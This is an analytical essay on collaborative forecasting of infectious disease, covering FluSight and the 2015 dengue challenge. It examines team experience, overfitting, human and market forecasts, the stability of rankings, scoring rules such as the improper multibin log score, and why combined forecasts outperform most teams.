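In FluSight's 2015–16 season, four returning teams entered a total of seven models, and seven new teams entered one each. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that the returning teams' models were significantly more accurate. For national forecasts of influenza-like illness (ILI) one to four weeks ahead, their average skill was 0.47, compared with 0.29 for the new teams' models.

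This evidence is weaker than it looks. The regression behind it used every weekly forecast for every region, but these came from only 14 models. If each model counts once, the gap of 0.17 between returning and new models has a margin of error of about 0.26. Five of the seven returning models were also ensembles, compared with one of the seven new ones, and the paper mentions adjusting for place and week but not for this difference. Two first-time teams had the best national forecasts of the season's start and peak, with average skills of 0.27 and 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the best returning team.

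Results from later seasons, however, show the same pattern. In the ten FluSight seasons that Hines and colleagues studied, teams with more years of participation tended to rank higher in accuracy, significantly so in four seasons. Chance alone would usually produce fewer significant results, about one in 20 tests, although the seasons are not fully independent because many of the same teams appear in several. The other six seasons are not strong evidence against an effect of experience, because a rank correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant in a season with 20 models.

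### Whether teams improve or weak teams leave

Experienced teams could be more accurate on average even if no team improves, because weaker teams may drop out. Suppose ten teams enter a contest, five with a skill of 0.5 and five with a skill of 0.3. If four of the weaker teams leave and ten newcomers with the original mix of skill arrive, the returning teams will average 0.47 and the newcomers 0.40.

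Four of the five teams from 2014–15 came back in 2015–16, so dropouts between those two seasons can't explain much of the 2015–16 result. But the number of teams had already fallen from nine to five after the first contest, and groups that entered early may have been stronger from the start.

The signs of selection are clearer in the first two hospital seasons, where the models that qualified in both were better to begin with. In Mathis and colleagues' published results, ten team models qualified in both seasons and 11 qualified only in 2021–22. The median relative WIS that season was 1.39 for the 11 and 1.03 for the ten. Five of the 11 came from one laboratory at Lehigh University, but the gap is even larger without them.

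Even this comparison mixes the effects of selection and learning. Mathis and colleagues count 13 groups with eligible forecasts in both seasons, but the ten models that qualified in both came from only nine of them. Some groups probably replaced a weak model with a better one, which is a way of learning from experience.

To separate selection from learning, researchers would need every team's first-season score, including the scores of teams that left. If selection is the main cause, the teams that stayed should have been better than the rest in their first season and improved little afterwards. If learning is the main cause, they should have started at about the same level as the rest and later done better than that season's newcomers. FluSight's past forecasts are public, so anyone could check this.

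A more direct test is to run a team's old and new models on the same season. InfluPaint, the generative AI model from the University of North Carolina, has been tested in nearly this way. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it ranked 20th of 27 on relative WIS in 2023–24, its second season, and 11th of 36 in its third. On average WIS, which does not adjust for skipped forecasts, it ranked 24th of 27 in its second season. An improved version that the developers later ran on that same season ranked fifth of 32.

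An easier winter can't explain that gain, but some of it may come from hindsight, because the developers ran the improved version on final data and had used the same season to compare possible settings. Experience also didn't make the model's forecasts less overconfident. Its 50% intervals covered 36% of outcomes in its first season, 29% in its second and 15% in its third, even though its third season was its best.

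Other teams also change their models often, so a team's record rarely reflects a single method. Delphi's *season summary 2025* calls the Carnegie Mellon entry a "moving target". According to the *season summary 2025 presentation*, the entry began on November 21, 2024, as a plain average of three models. Delphi changed how it combined them six days later and made another change on December 11. Delphi has also rerun the season with its updated methods. This removes the effect of an easy or hard winter but again gives the newer version the benefit of hindsight.

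### How tuning goes wrong

Experience should help teams avoid overfitting, which means tuning a model so closely to past data that it reproduces chance features of those years as well as lasting patterns. Epidemic forecasters are especially prone to overfitting because they have so few seasons to learn from.

Even a simple choice between versions of a model can go wrong. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each version's average score over four seasons by 0.5 points up or down. The version with the best score will look about 0.9 points better than it is. With 16 seasons, luck would move each average by only about 0.25 points, and the version with the best score would look about 0.5 points better than it is.

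The most extreme example is Team M in the 2015 dengue challenge. Between the training and testing seasons, it fell from best to worst on both the season total and peak incidence for San Juan.

The supplement by Johansson and colleagues lists the San Juan model's settings as 21 dimensions with a time delay of 3. In models of this kind, that usually means each forecast depends on 21 past counts, spaced three weeks apart, with a separate flexible curve for each. Those counts span 61 weeks, and San Juan's 19 earlier seasons contain only about 16 non-overlapping stretches of that length, so the model had far too little data to learn 21 curves reliably.

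Team M used a much simpler seasonal model for Iquitos, with six coefficients, than it did for San Juan. In Iquitos, its average score over the three targets fell by 0.45 points between the training and testing seasons, less than the baseline's. In San Juan, its score fell by 4.45 points, while the baseline's fell by about 0.6. Because the same team made both sets of forecasts, the flexible model it used for San Juan is a more likely cause of the failure there than a general lack of skill.

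The failure was worse because Team M didn't update its forecasts within a season. A team that updates can correct a bad early forecast as new counts come in. Team M's forecast stayed the same at all seven deadlines in the first half of the season, so a single mistake was scored seven times. Its training scores should also have been a warning, because it is suspicious when a model that ignores the current season's data beats every model that uses them, although the training seasons were fairly easy for the baseline too.

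The table compares Team M's scores for weeks 0 to 24 with those of three other teams that tuned their models in different ways.

| Entry | San Juan season total, training | Testing | Iquitos peak incidence, training | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team M | −0.74 | −7.66 | −4.30 | −5.78 |
| Team F | −1.47 | −3.98 | −1.45 | −5.45 |
| Team O | −0.91 | −2.84 | −6.11 | −5.24 |
| Team J (Delphi) | −1.33 | −1.99 | −1.47 | −2.27 |
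| Baseline | −0.85 | −2.15 | −1.83 | −2.88 |

Team F began with many case and environmental variables at different time lags and kept those that gave the best fit. For peak incidence in Iquitos, this produced the best training score of any team, just ahead of Delphi's. In the testing seasons, Team F's score fell by 4.0 points and Delphi's by 0.8.

### Validation that leaves out whole seasons

Delphi guarded against overfitting by using leave-one-out cross-validation to weight its three component models. With 15 past seasons, a team using this method fits its model to 14, forecasts the one it left out, and repeats this until it has forecast every season. It then chooses the settings with the best average score across those forecasts.

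The team has to hold out whole seasons, because neighboring weeks are so similar. A model trained on a week with 500 cases and another with 600 two weeks later can easily estimate about 550 for the week between. A team that holds out scattered weeks will therefore think its model forecasts much better than it does.

For influenza, the team should also leave out the same season in every state, because training on one state's season gives a model a lot of information about its neighbor's. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports an average correlation of 0.82 between states' epidemic curves in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

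Cross-validation only helps if it tests what the contest will score. Team O also used it, but to minimise the error of its single-number forecasts, whereas the contest scored probabilities. In the first half of the testing seasons, Team O beat the null model on only one of six targets. Delphi's method differed in other ways too, including its use of several models, so its better results can't be attributed to validation alone.

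Even when a team uses it properly, the method lets a model learn from later seasons when it forecasts earlier ones, which is impossible in real use. A team can avoid this by training only on earlier seasons, but it then has very little training data for its first few tests. A team that tries 100 versions on the same held-out seasons and keeps the best has also started to fit those seasons, so it needs a final test on a season it did not use to make its choices.

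In FluSight's real-time contest for the 2017–18 season, four teams pooled 21 models, using the weights that would have been most accurate in past seasons. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* reports that the combined forecast was more accurate on average than any of the 21 models, in an unusually severe season. Tuning on past seasons can work when a team has enough of them. But before 2024–25, Delphi had only two usable seasons of hospital data, so leaving one out would have left a single season to learn from.

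### Forecasts from crowds and experts

People can also apply their experience directly, by forecasting without a model. In Epicast, a system built at Carnegie Mellon, volunteers looked at a chart of the current influenza season and drew the rest of the curve by hand. They could see past seasons and influenza news but not each other's drawings. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* describes Epicast's first two seasons. The participants, 48 in the first season and 23 in the second, ranged from public health experts to laypeople.

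The crowd did well over short horizons. Its median forecast was usually closer to the outcome than those of four statistical systems, and one week ahead it was within 10% of the actual value almost half the time. It also narrowly led CDC's short-term comparison for 2015–16, with a skill of 0.695 against 0.693 for a statistical ensemble. On average, experts' predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the other volunteers.

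The statistical systems almost always had better logarithmic scores than Epicast for the timing and height of the peak. This may be partly because Epicast asked each person for a single curve and treated disagreement between people as uncertainty. If everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that ILI will stay level, they may all draw a flat line, and the combined forecast will look almost certain.

Human forecasters are also hard to test on past seasons. Epicast's developers could not cross-validate their method because each forecast took so much volunteer effort, and participants might remember how an old season ended. Past experience may also help less with a new disease. When 12 experts used Epicast to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, through the Americas in 2014–15, more than half of their ten-week forecasts were off by over 50%. Their entry was not among the contest's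 six winners.

Judgment may help most when an epidemic is changing quickly, as it was in late 2022. Only Lehigh University's "humanjudgment" entry kept the coverage of its 95% intervals above 80% then, though that entry was incomplete. Human entries are rare partly because of the workload. A complete set for that season was about 6,200 forecasts, each with 23 quantiles.

One way around this is to ask people only a few important questions and use a model to forecast the rest. McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues collected 696 forecasts of the timing and height of the 2023–24 influenza peak in ten states from 25 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website (*Chimeric Forecasting*, 2024). They fitted the same mechanistic model twice, once to hospital admissions alone and once to admissions and the human forecasts.

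Adding the human forecasts improved predictions of the peak and of weekly admissions more than four weeks ahead. With admissions data alone, the model tended to greatly overestimate how many people were susceptible, so it projected explosive growth. The human forecasts reduced this growth, sometimes too much, which made the model worse at forecasting one to four weeks ahead near the peak. McAndrew and colleagues also used a second model to extend the human forecasts to the other 40 states, which worked about as well for the peak's timing but less well for its height.

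These results cover one moderate season and one fairly weak model, so they don't show that human forecasts would improve a leading FluSight entry. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compares Pennsylvania health officials' forecasts for the 2024–25 season with a model's, but on only two questions, too few to show which are more accurate.

People did less well against models when they had to work out how one count follows from another, as deaths follow from cases. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a small crowd of researchers and volunteers beat the combined forecast of many models on cases but not on deaths. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people matched the models on cases and did worse on deaths. Deaths lag cases, and a model can estimate that relationship from data more easily than a person can guess it.

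The largest experiment suggests that general forecasting skill and medical knowledge both matter. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) asked 562 volunteers 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better.

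| Forecast (54 questions) | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 |
| Median volunteer | 0.465 |
| Plain average of all volunteers | 0.331 |
| Weighted combination | 0.245 |

The typical volunteer did no better than chance, although more than half of the volunteers were public health professionals. A weighted combination of their forecasts beat every individual. It used only the most recent 30% of forecasts and gave more weight to people who updated often and had been accurate before. It also made the average more confident, because the crowd tended to be too cautious.

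Five of the ten best volunteers had already done well in a market for political and business forecasts, though such people made up less than a quarter of all volunteers. The chance of that many reaching the top ten by luck is about 6%. The overall winner was one of the few volunteers with both this experience and a career in public health.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to forecast well. A contract might pay $1 if an outcome happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders can use any information, including news and other people's models.

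In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) tested this on Polymarket, an online betting market. They scored 16 weekly markets from January to May 2026 that took bets on the season's cumulative influenza hospitalisation rate. To compare the markets with FluSight, they converted each FluSight team's one-week-ahead forecasts into probabilities for the bins the markets used.

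The market typically gave the right bin a probability of about 0.78. A cumulative rate is easier to forecast because it changes little in a week, and most FluSight entries did better. The paper places the market between the 14th and 23rd percentiles of those entries. CDC's combined forecast beat it on every score.

A weak forecast can still be useful if it contains information that the others lack. Dudley and Magdaleno therefore looked for the best mix of the market and CDC's combined forecast. On two of three scores, the market had no weight in the best mix. On the third, it had a weight of 18% and improved the score by less than 1%. They chose these weights using the same 16 markets, which should have favored the market, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the market added little.

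The market's prices also contained obvious mistakes. A cumulative rate cannot fall, yet in the first market traders put 7.8% of the probability on values below the latest published figure. This share dropped to about 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. Trading averaged only $15,000 to $25,000 a week, compared with about $3.7 billion in total on the 2024 US presidential election. With so little money at stake, experts had little reason to correct a wrong price.

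Measles markets also did badly. A standard time-series model that used only past case counts had logarithmic scores about 34% better than the markets' and beat them in every month from January to April 2026.

The comparison with FluSight may favor the market less than Dudley and Magdaleno suggest. They averaged the market's scores over each contract's whole life, which includes late prices that reflect newer data than the teams had, but may also include early prices from before the teams submitted their forecasts. Using only prices at the FluSight deadline would be fairer. The study also covers only part of one influenza season, and a market with more traders could do better.

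## The view that rankings reflect chance and scoring rules

Differences in models, calibration, data and experience can explain a ranking only if the ranking reflects lasting differences between the teams. A sceptic would say that much of a ranking doesn't, because a team can do well in one season by luck and another scoring rule could reorder the same forecasts. The winners have changed often. Four different models led FluSight's first four hospital-admissions seasons (the fourth by Delphi's calculation), and five teams shared the six top places in the 2015 dengue challenge.

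### How many independent tests a season contains

A complete FluSight entry for 2022–23 contained 6,240 forecasts, covering 52 places, 30 weeks and four horizons. But these were forecasts of only 1,716 weekly admission counts, because teams forecast most counts four times as the date approached. The counts also tend to rise and fall together across states, so a team that expected admissions to level off in November 2022 was wrong in many states.

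If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between places is 0.5, 52 places provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even if the correlation is only 0.1, they provide as much as between eight and nine. If a season is worth 30 independent tests, one for each week, the margin of error on a team's average score is about 14 times as wide as it would be with 6,240 independent tests.

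This somewhat overstates the problem. A surprise that hurts two teams equally doesn't affect their ranking, which depends on the difference between their scores. Teams with different methods can also fail in different weeks.

The dengue contest had far fewer outcomes. Each team made 28 forecasts of San Juan's season total during the first halves of the four testing seasons, but these concerned only four totals. If 16 teams were equally good and luck alone decided which eight finished in the top half each season, there would still be a 70% chance that at least one team would finish there in all four seasons and look reliably good.

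### Whether dengue teams kept their ranks

If rankings were mostly luck, a team's rank in one set of seasons would do little to predict its rank in the next. Readers can check this with the scores that Johansson and colleagues published, although they don't report the calculation. The table ranks the 16 teams on their forecasts of San Juan's season total, using forecasts from weeks 0 to 24.

| Team | Training rank (score) | Testing rank (score) |
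| --- | --- | --- |
| M | 1 (−0.74) | 16 (−7.66) |
| O | 2 (−0.91) | 8 (−2.84) |
| H | 3 (−0.93) | 6 (−2.64) |
| G (Areté) | 4 (−0.99) | 2 (−1.99) |
| B (Johns Hopkins) | 5 (−1.17) | 3 (−2.04) |
| N (San Francisco) | 6 (−1.25) | 5 (−2.18) |
| J (Delphi) | 7 (−1.33) | 1 (−1.99) |
| F | 8 (−1.47) | 10 (−3.98) |
| P | 9 (−1.81) | 13 (−4.55) |
| E (VectorBiTE) | 10 (−1.91) | 7 (−2.81) |
| C | 11 (−2.09) | 4 (−2.13) |
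| I | 12 (−2.12) | 9 (−3.32) |
| K | 13 (−2.18) | 12 (−4.38) |
| L | 14 (−2.60) | 11 (−4.19) |
| D | 15 (−4.83) | 15 (−5.07) |
| A | 16 (−5.04) | 14 (−4.79) |

The rank correlation here is 0.39, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in seven, so this result alone is weak evidence of lasting skill.

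Team M, which overfitted its San Juan model, has a large effect on the correlation. Without that team, the correlation is 0.69, which would rarely occur by chance. But leaving out the team that fits the pattern worst, after seeing the results, makes the rankings look more stable than they were.

Keeping all the teams and using more of the data is fairer. The other five combinations of city and target have correlations of 0.38 to 0.53. Averaging each team's ranks over all six gives a correlation of 0.57 between training and testing seasons, which chance would produce about one time in 50. Averaging probably helps because a team's luck on one target partly cancels its luck on another.

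In forecasts of San Juan's season total, the weak teams' rankings changed less between the training and testing seasons than the strong teams' did. The four worst teams in training finished 11th, 12th, 14th and 15th in testing, while the top four finished 16th, eighth, sixth and second. A health department could have used the training scores to avoid some poor models, but not to pick the best one.

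A fall in rank may also reflect overfitting rather than bad luck, because teams already had the results of the training seasons.

### Whether FluSight models kept their ranks

FluSight offers a cleaner comparison, because teams made all their forecasts before the outcomes were known. The next table covers the ten team models that Mathis and colleagues scored for both 2021–22 and 2022–23, ranked only against each other. The last two columns give relative WIS calculated on log-transformed counts.

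| Model | 2021–22 rank (relative WIS) | 2022–23 rank (relative WIS) | Log counts, 2021–22 | Log counts, 2022–23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 1 (0.74) | 2 (0.67) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| PSI-DICE | 2 (0.83) | 3 (0.70) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| UMass-trends_ensemble | 3 (0.85) | 4 (0.80) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| SGroup-RandomForest | 4 (0.91) | 6 (0.82) | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 5 (1.02) | 1 (0.61) | 1.07 | 0.66 |
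| GT-FluFNP | 6= (1.03) | 5 (0.81) | 0.98 | – |
| SigSci-TSENS | 6= (1.03) | 8 (1.00) | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| CU-ensemble | 8 (1.08) | 7 (0.83) | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 9 (1.27) | 9 (1.11) | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| SigSci-CREG | 10 (1.97) | 10 (1.33) | 2.06 | 1.16 |

The rank correlation between the models' rankings in the two seasons is 0.83, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. The seasons were very different, one late and slow and the other early and fast, so the models' order didn't depend on one kind of epidemic.

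MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH moved the most, from slightly worse than the baseline to the best score of any team. Without it, the correlation would be 0.95. A health department that chose its model by the 2021–22 results would have passed over MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, but that season's winner, CMU-TimeSeries, was second best the next season.

The comparison includes only models that returned, which could bias the correlation in either direction. Many weak models dropped out, and a narrower range of quality usually lowers a correlation. But the teams that returned with the same model may have had more stable methods, which would raise it. The result also depends on the scale. On log counts, the correlation is about 0.6 for the nine models with both scores, and chance would produce one that strong about one time in 11.

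With so few teams, the 95% margins overlap, running from about −0.1 to 0.7 for San Juan's season total and from about 0.4 to nearly 1 for FluSight. These results therefore don't show that influenza rankings are much more stable than dengue rankings.

The strongest evidence against this view comes from the earlier influenza seasons. Delphi had the highest overall skill four seasons in a row, in contests with 5, 11, 21 and 22 teams. If every team had been equally likely to win each season, the chance of the same team winning all four would have been about 1 in 5,000. The chance is higher if a team had several entries, but still very small.

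### Formal tests of differences between teams

Few contest evaluations test whether the gaps between individual teams are larger than chance would produce. Hines and colleagues used formal tests to compare types of model and levels of experience, but those tests don't show whether the first-placed team was really better than the fifth. Mathis and colleagues report each model's relative WIS without a margin of error in their main results, even though four of the ten models above scored between 0.80 and 0.83 in 2022–23.

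The usual way to compare two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between their scores across dates is too large to be luck. Bracher and colleagues explain that the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many related places, and that forecasts for several horizons raise similar problems. One suggestion is to treat a team's forecasts for the coming weeks as a single path and score them together, but this doesn't solve the problem of related places.

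For the 2020 West Nile contest, Holcomb and colleagues formally compared teams' average scores using an analysis of variance, followed by Tukey's test, which allows for the number of pairs being compared. This method tends to produce too many significant differences when counties' scores are related, but even so, there was no significant difference between the leading team and a simple model of past counts.

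An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting each season once, but this takes years. If two teams are equally good, one will beat the other five seasons in a row about 6% of the time. A team therefore needs six straight wins over a rival to meet the usual 5% standard, and FluSight had completed only five hospital-admissions seasons by mid-2026.

### Bins and zero probabilities

Scoring rules can change a ranking even if luck plays no part. In the dengue contest, the number of bins mostly affected comparisons between targets. Johansson and colleagues estimated by regression that scores fell by 0.026 for each extra bin, or about one point between a target with 11 bins and one with 52. For Iquitos, Team C scored lower on the peak week (−3.36) than on the season total (−2.47), but it beat the null model by 0.59 points on the peak week and fell short of it by 0.07 on the season total.

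The number of bins affects every team's score on a target, but the boundaries between bins can change the teams' order. Suppose a team gives San Juan a 60% chance of 2,000 to 2,999 cases and a 20% chance of 1,000 to 1,999. The team scores −0.51 if the season ends with 2,010 cases and −1.61 if it ends with 1,990. If the team made this forecast at every deadline in one of four seasons, the 20-case difference would change its four-season average by 0.27 points. The top five teams on this target finished within 0.2 points of one another.

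How the organisers treated zeros mattered more. Six teams gave zero probability to a San Juan season total that later occurred, and the organisers changed those zeros to 0.001. Under the strict logarithmic score, all six would have tied for last place with a score of minus infinity. Team M, which finished last under the actual rule, would have come tenth.

For their regression, the organisers raised every probability below 0.001 to that level, not just exact zeros as in the published rankings.

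Limits like these also make a score improper. Bracher and colleagues note that this applies to FluSight's minimum of −10, because a team can lower an already tiny probability to zero without further penalty and assign the difference to other outcomes.

Choosing between the logarithmic score and the WIS can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second does better on the WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because most of its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, a planner preparing for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with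 the second. The WIS therefore seems the better guide here, although both forecasts were far too low.

### FluSight's multibin score

Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used a version of the logarithmic score that gave credit for near misses. The score was the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the correct bin and its neighbors. In an example from CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If it starts in week 45, the team scores ln(0.6) = −0.51, whereas the ordinary score would be ln(0.3) = −1.20.

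In 2015–16, the scoring rule gave credit for one bin on either side of the correct bin for every target. By 2016–17, it gave credit for five bins on either side, each 0.1 percentage points wide, for forecasts of influenza-like illness (ILI), but still only one week on either side for forecasts of timing.

The practical case for this was that a health department would hardly act differently if ILI were 3.1% instead of 3.0%, and that a small data revision could move the outcome into the next bin. Supporters said the score measured "accuracy of practical significance".

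Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, proved that the score was improper, so a team could expect to do better by misreporting what it believed. In the simplest example, a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5:

| Actual peak | Honest forecast (1/3 each) | All probability on week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 3 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 0 | 0 |
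| Week 5 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Expected score | −0.27 | 0 |

The false claim of certainty never scores worse and usually scores better.

The general proof rests on "blurring" a forecast, which means spreading each bin's probability equally over itself and the *d* bins on either side. For any forecast that leaves the outermost bins empty:

Multibin score = ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred forecast + ln(2d + 1)

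The last term is the same for every forecast. Because the ordinary score is proper, a team gets its best expected score when the *blurred* forecast matches its real belief, so it should submit a forecast narrower than that belief. Suppose a team believes the peak has probabilities of 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12 in weeks 2 to 6. If it instead submits 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for weeks 3 to 5 and zero for weeks 2 and 6, its expected score rises from −0.447 to −0.375.

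The submission that scores best can also favor a week the forecaster thinks is less likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster who gives week 2 a 60% chance would score best by reporting a 91% chance for week 3.

Bracher then applied the method to real national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For forecasts one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to values around the outcome from 0.74 to 0.83. The smallest gain, for the height of the peak, was 0.03 points, or about 3% more probability, while the top two entries in CDC's short-term comparison for 2015–16 were only 0.3% apart. Some altered ILI forecasts had many spikes with gaps between them, which would have made them useless to a health official.

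Reich, Osthus and colleagues, including two CDC scientists, replied in *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, which discusses how useful different scores are in public health. Several of them also worked on the FluSight Network, a four-team project that pooled 21 models. The network's paper, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, acknowledges that the score could encourage teams to alter their forecasts but reports that the network's teams did not.

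Bracher also strongly doubted that anyone had deliberately exploited the score, and was more concerned that teams might do so by accident. A team that tunes its model for the best multibin score on past seasons may produce forecasts that are too narrow. The network had tuned most of its individual models to the ordinary score but its combined forecasts to the multibin score. Tuning the combined forecasts could distort them less than reshaping each forecast would have, because the network could change only the weight given to each model.

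The flaw probably doesn't explain Delphi's four wins, because Brooks and colleagues, who describe Delphi's method, used the ordinary score to choose the weights for their models.

CDC adopted the ordinary single-bin score in 2019–20. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. Bracher had suggested that organisers could still publish a measure that was easier to understand alongside a proper score, which would keep most of the practical benefit without rewarding false confidence.

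### Counts or their logarithms

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the WIS measures absolute distance. If a state has 100 admissions, a forecast of 400 misses by 300 and a forecast of 25 misses by 75. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal, because both forecasts are wrong by a factor of four. Scoring raw counts therefore penalizes large overestimates much more than large underestimates.

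Scoring forecasts on log counts instead of raw counts moved JHU_IDD-CovidSP from last to fifth among the 16 qualifying team models in 2022–23. Its relative WIS was 1.88 on raw counts but 0.82 on log counts, well ahead of the baseline. A few large states can't fully explain the difference, because the model did worse than the baseline on raw counts in about two-thirds of places. More likely, it greatly overestimated admissions in some busy weeks and was reasonably accurate in percentage terms the rest of the time.

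Most leading models did well on either scale. The same four teams led in 2022–23, though PSI-DICE and MIGHTE-Nsemble moved ahead of CMU-TimeSeries. Rankings changed more lower down, where three models that had beaten the baseline on raw counts no longer did, and two others now beat it.

Mathis and colleagues write that the transformation left every team's rank unchanged in 2021–22, but the scores in their table contradict this. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH fell from sixth to 11th of 21 team models, and the number of team models that beat the baseline rose from five to seven.

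Bosse (2024) found the same kind of effect in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where taking logarithms before scoring changed the ranking of forecasters. The right scale depends on the purpose. A planner deciding how many extra beds to open should care about errors in the number of admissions, while someone tracking how fast an epidemic is growing should care about proportional errors.

### Missing forecasts

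Under the early FluSight rules, a missed or invalid forecast scored −10. If a team averaged −1.0 over 27 weeks and then missed the 28th, its average fell to −1.32 and its skill from 0.37 to 0.27. A ranking under this rule measures reliability as well as accuracy. That is reasonable for a health department that needs a forecast every week, but misleading for anyone trying to find the best method.

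The hospital-admissions rules exclude models that submitted less than 75% of the forecasts. This removed three of 24 models in 2021–22 and 12 of 28 in 2022–23, so a team's rank in the second season depended partly on which rivals qualified.

For the models that remain, the adjustment for skipped forecasts can decide whether they beat the baseline. InfluPaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts in 2022–23, and its average WIS was 10% lower than the baseline's. But when Mathis and colleagues compared each pair of models only on forecasts both had made, InfluPaint's relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. It had probably skipped some of the harder forecasts. Columbia University's CU-ensemble, which submitted 84%, improved from 8% better than the baseline to 17% better. The adjustment lowered InfluPaint's rank from ninth to 13th and raised CU-ensemble's from 11th to eighth.

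For 2023–24, CDC used geometric means to make models with different sets of forecasts easier to compare. Geometric means also give less weight to a few very large errors. If a model has twice the baseline's error on one forecast and half on another, the two cancel out.

### The choice of baseline

Scoring the same forecasts against a different baseline doesn't change the teams' order, but it can greatly change how many of them look successful. For the season total of dengue cases in Iquitos, only two teams beat the null model, while ten beat the seasonal baseline, which had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. For the peak week there, nine teams beat the null model and none beat the seasonal baseline.

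Expressing scores relative to a reference can also hide how far apart two teams are. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues that this often misleads, because only the original scores can be compared directly. On San Juan's peak incidence, for example, Areté scored −1.23 and VectorBiTE −1.43, a gap of 0.20, which means that Areté typically gave the right bin 22% more probability. The scores become 49% and 40% when converted to improvements on the null model's −2.40, and the difference of nine percentage points does not show how much more probability Areté gave.

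## Why combined forecasts are more dependable than most teams

Rankings change enough from season to season that a health department can't count on picking the best team in advance. It can avoid the choice by combining all the teams' forecasts into one. Partly for mathematical reasons, the combined forecast usually beats most of the teams, though it doesn't always beat the best one.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

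When forecasts come in bins, organisers can average the teams' probabilities for each bin. The organisers of the dengue contest did this, and so did CDC in the ILI seasons. Statisticians call the result a linear pool.

When teams submit forecasts as quantiles, organisers can combine them by taking the median of the teams' values for each quantile. If three teams put the 97.5% quantile at 150, 180 and 400 admissions, the combined value is 180. The CDC chose this method when it switched to forecasts of hospital admissions in 2021–22.

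Averaging teams' probabilities keeps their disagreement as real uncertainty, while combining their quantiles treats much of it as random error that cancels out. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two bell-curve forecasts. One team's is centered on 100 cases, with a 95% interval of about 80–120, and the other's is centered on 120, with an interval of 110–130. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps and an interval of about 84–128. Averaging the quantiles, which with only two teams is the same as taking the median of each, gives a single hump at 110 and an interval of about 95–125.

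### Why an average of probabilities beats the average team

An average of forecast probabilities never has a worse logarithmic score than the mean score of the forecasts being averaged. The proof uses the fact that ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1 and equals it only at *x* = 1.

Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that *n* teams gave to the bin where the outcome fell, and let *A* be their average.

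1. Replace *x* with pᵢ/A for each team. This gives ln pᵢ − ln A ≤ pᵢ/A − 1.
2. Average both sides over all the teams. The left side becomes the teams' mean score minus ln A. The right side becomes A/A − 1, which is zero.
3. The teams' mean score is therefore at most ln A, which is the combined forecast's score.

This holds for every forecast, so it also holds for the average over a season. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages and curves, and shows that it also holds for the Brier score.

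Suppose one team gives the right bin a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.001. Their log scores are −0.92 and −6.91, which average −3.91. A combined forecast that averages their probabilities gives the bin 0.2005 and scores −1.61. The gain is large because averaging removes most of the penalty for the second team's near-zero probability.

If the first team gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.40 every week and the second gives it 0.001, the combined forecast scores worse than the first team, and a health department would do better to use that team alone. But if the teams take turns giving the higher probability, each averages a log score of −3.91, while the combined forecast scores −1.61 every week. A combination can therefore beat its best member when the members fail at different times. In the 2020 West Nile contest, however, a simple model of past counts outscored the combination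 that included it.

An average of *n* forecasts can also never score more than ln *n* below its best member, because it gives the right bin at least 1/*n* of the probability that member gave it. That limit is 0.69 points for two forecasts and 2.83 for the 17 in the dengue combination.

For some other scores, averaging the members' probabilities produces a forecast whose error exactly equals the members' average error minus a measure of how much they disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves this for a family of scores that includes the CRPS, which the WIS approximates.

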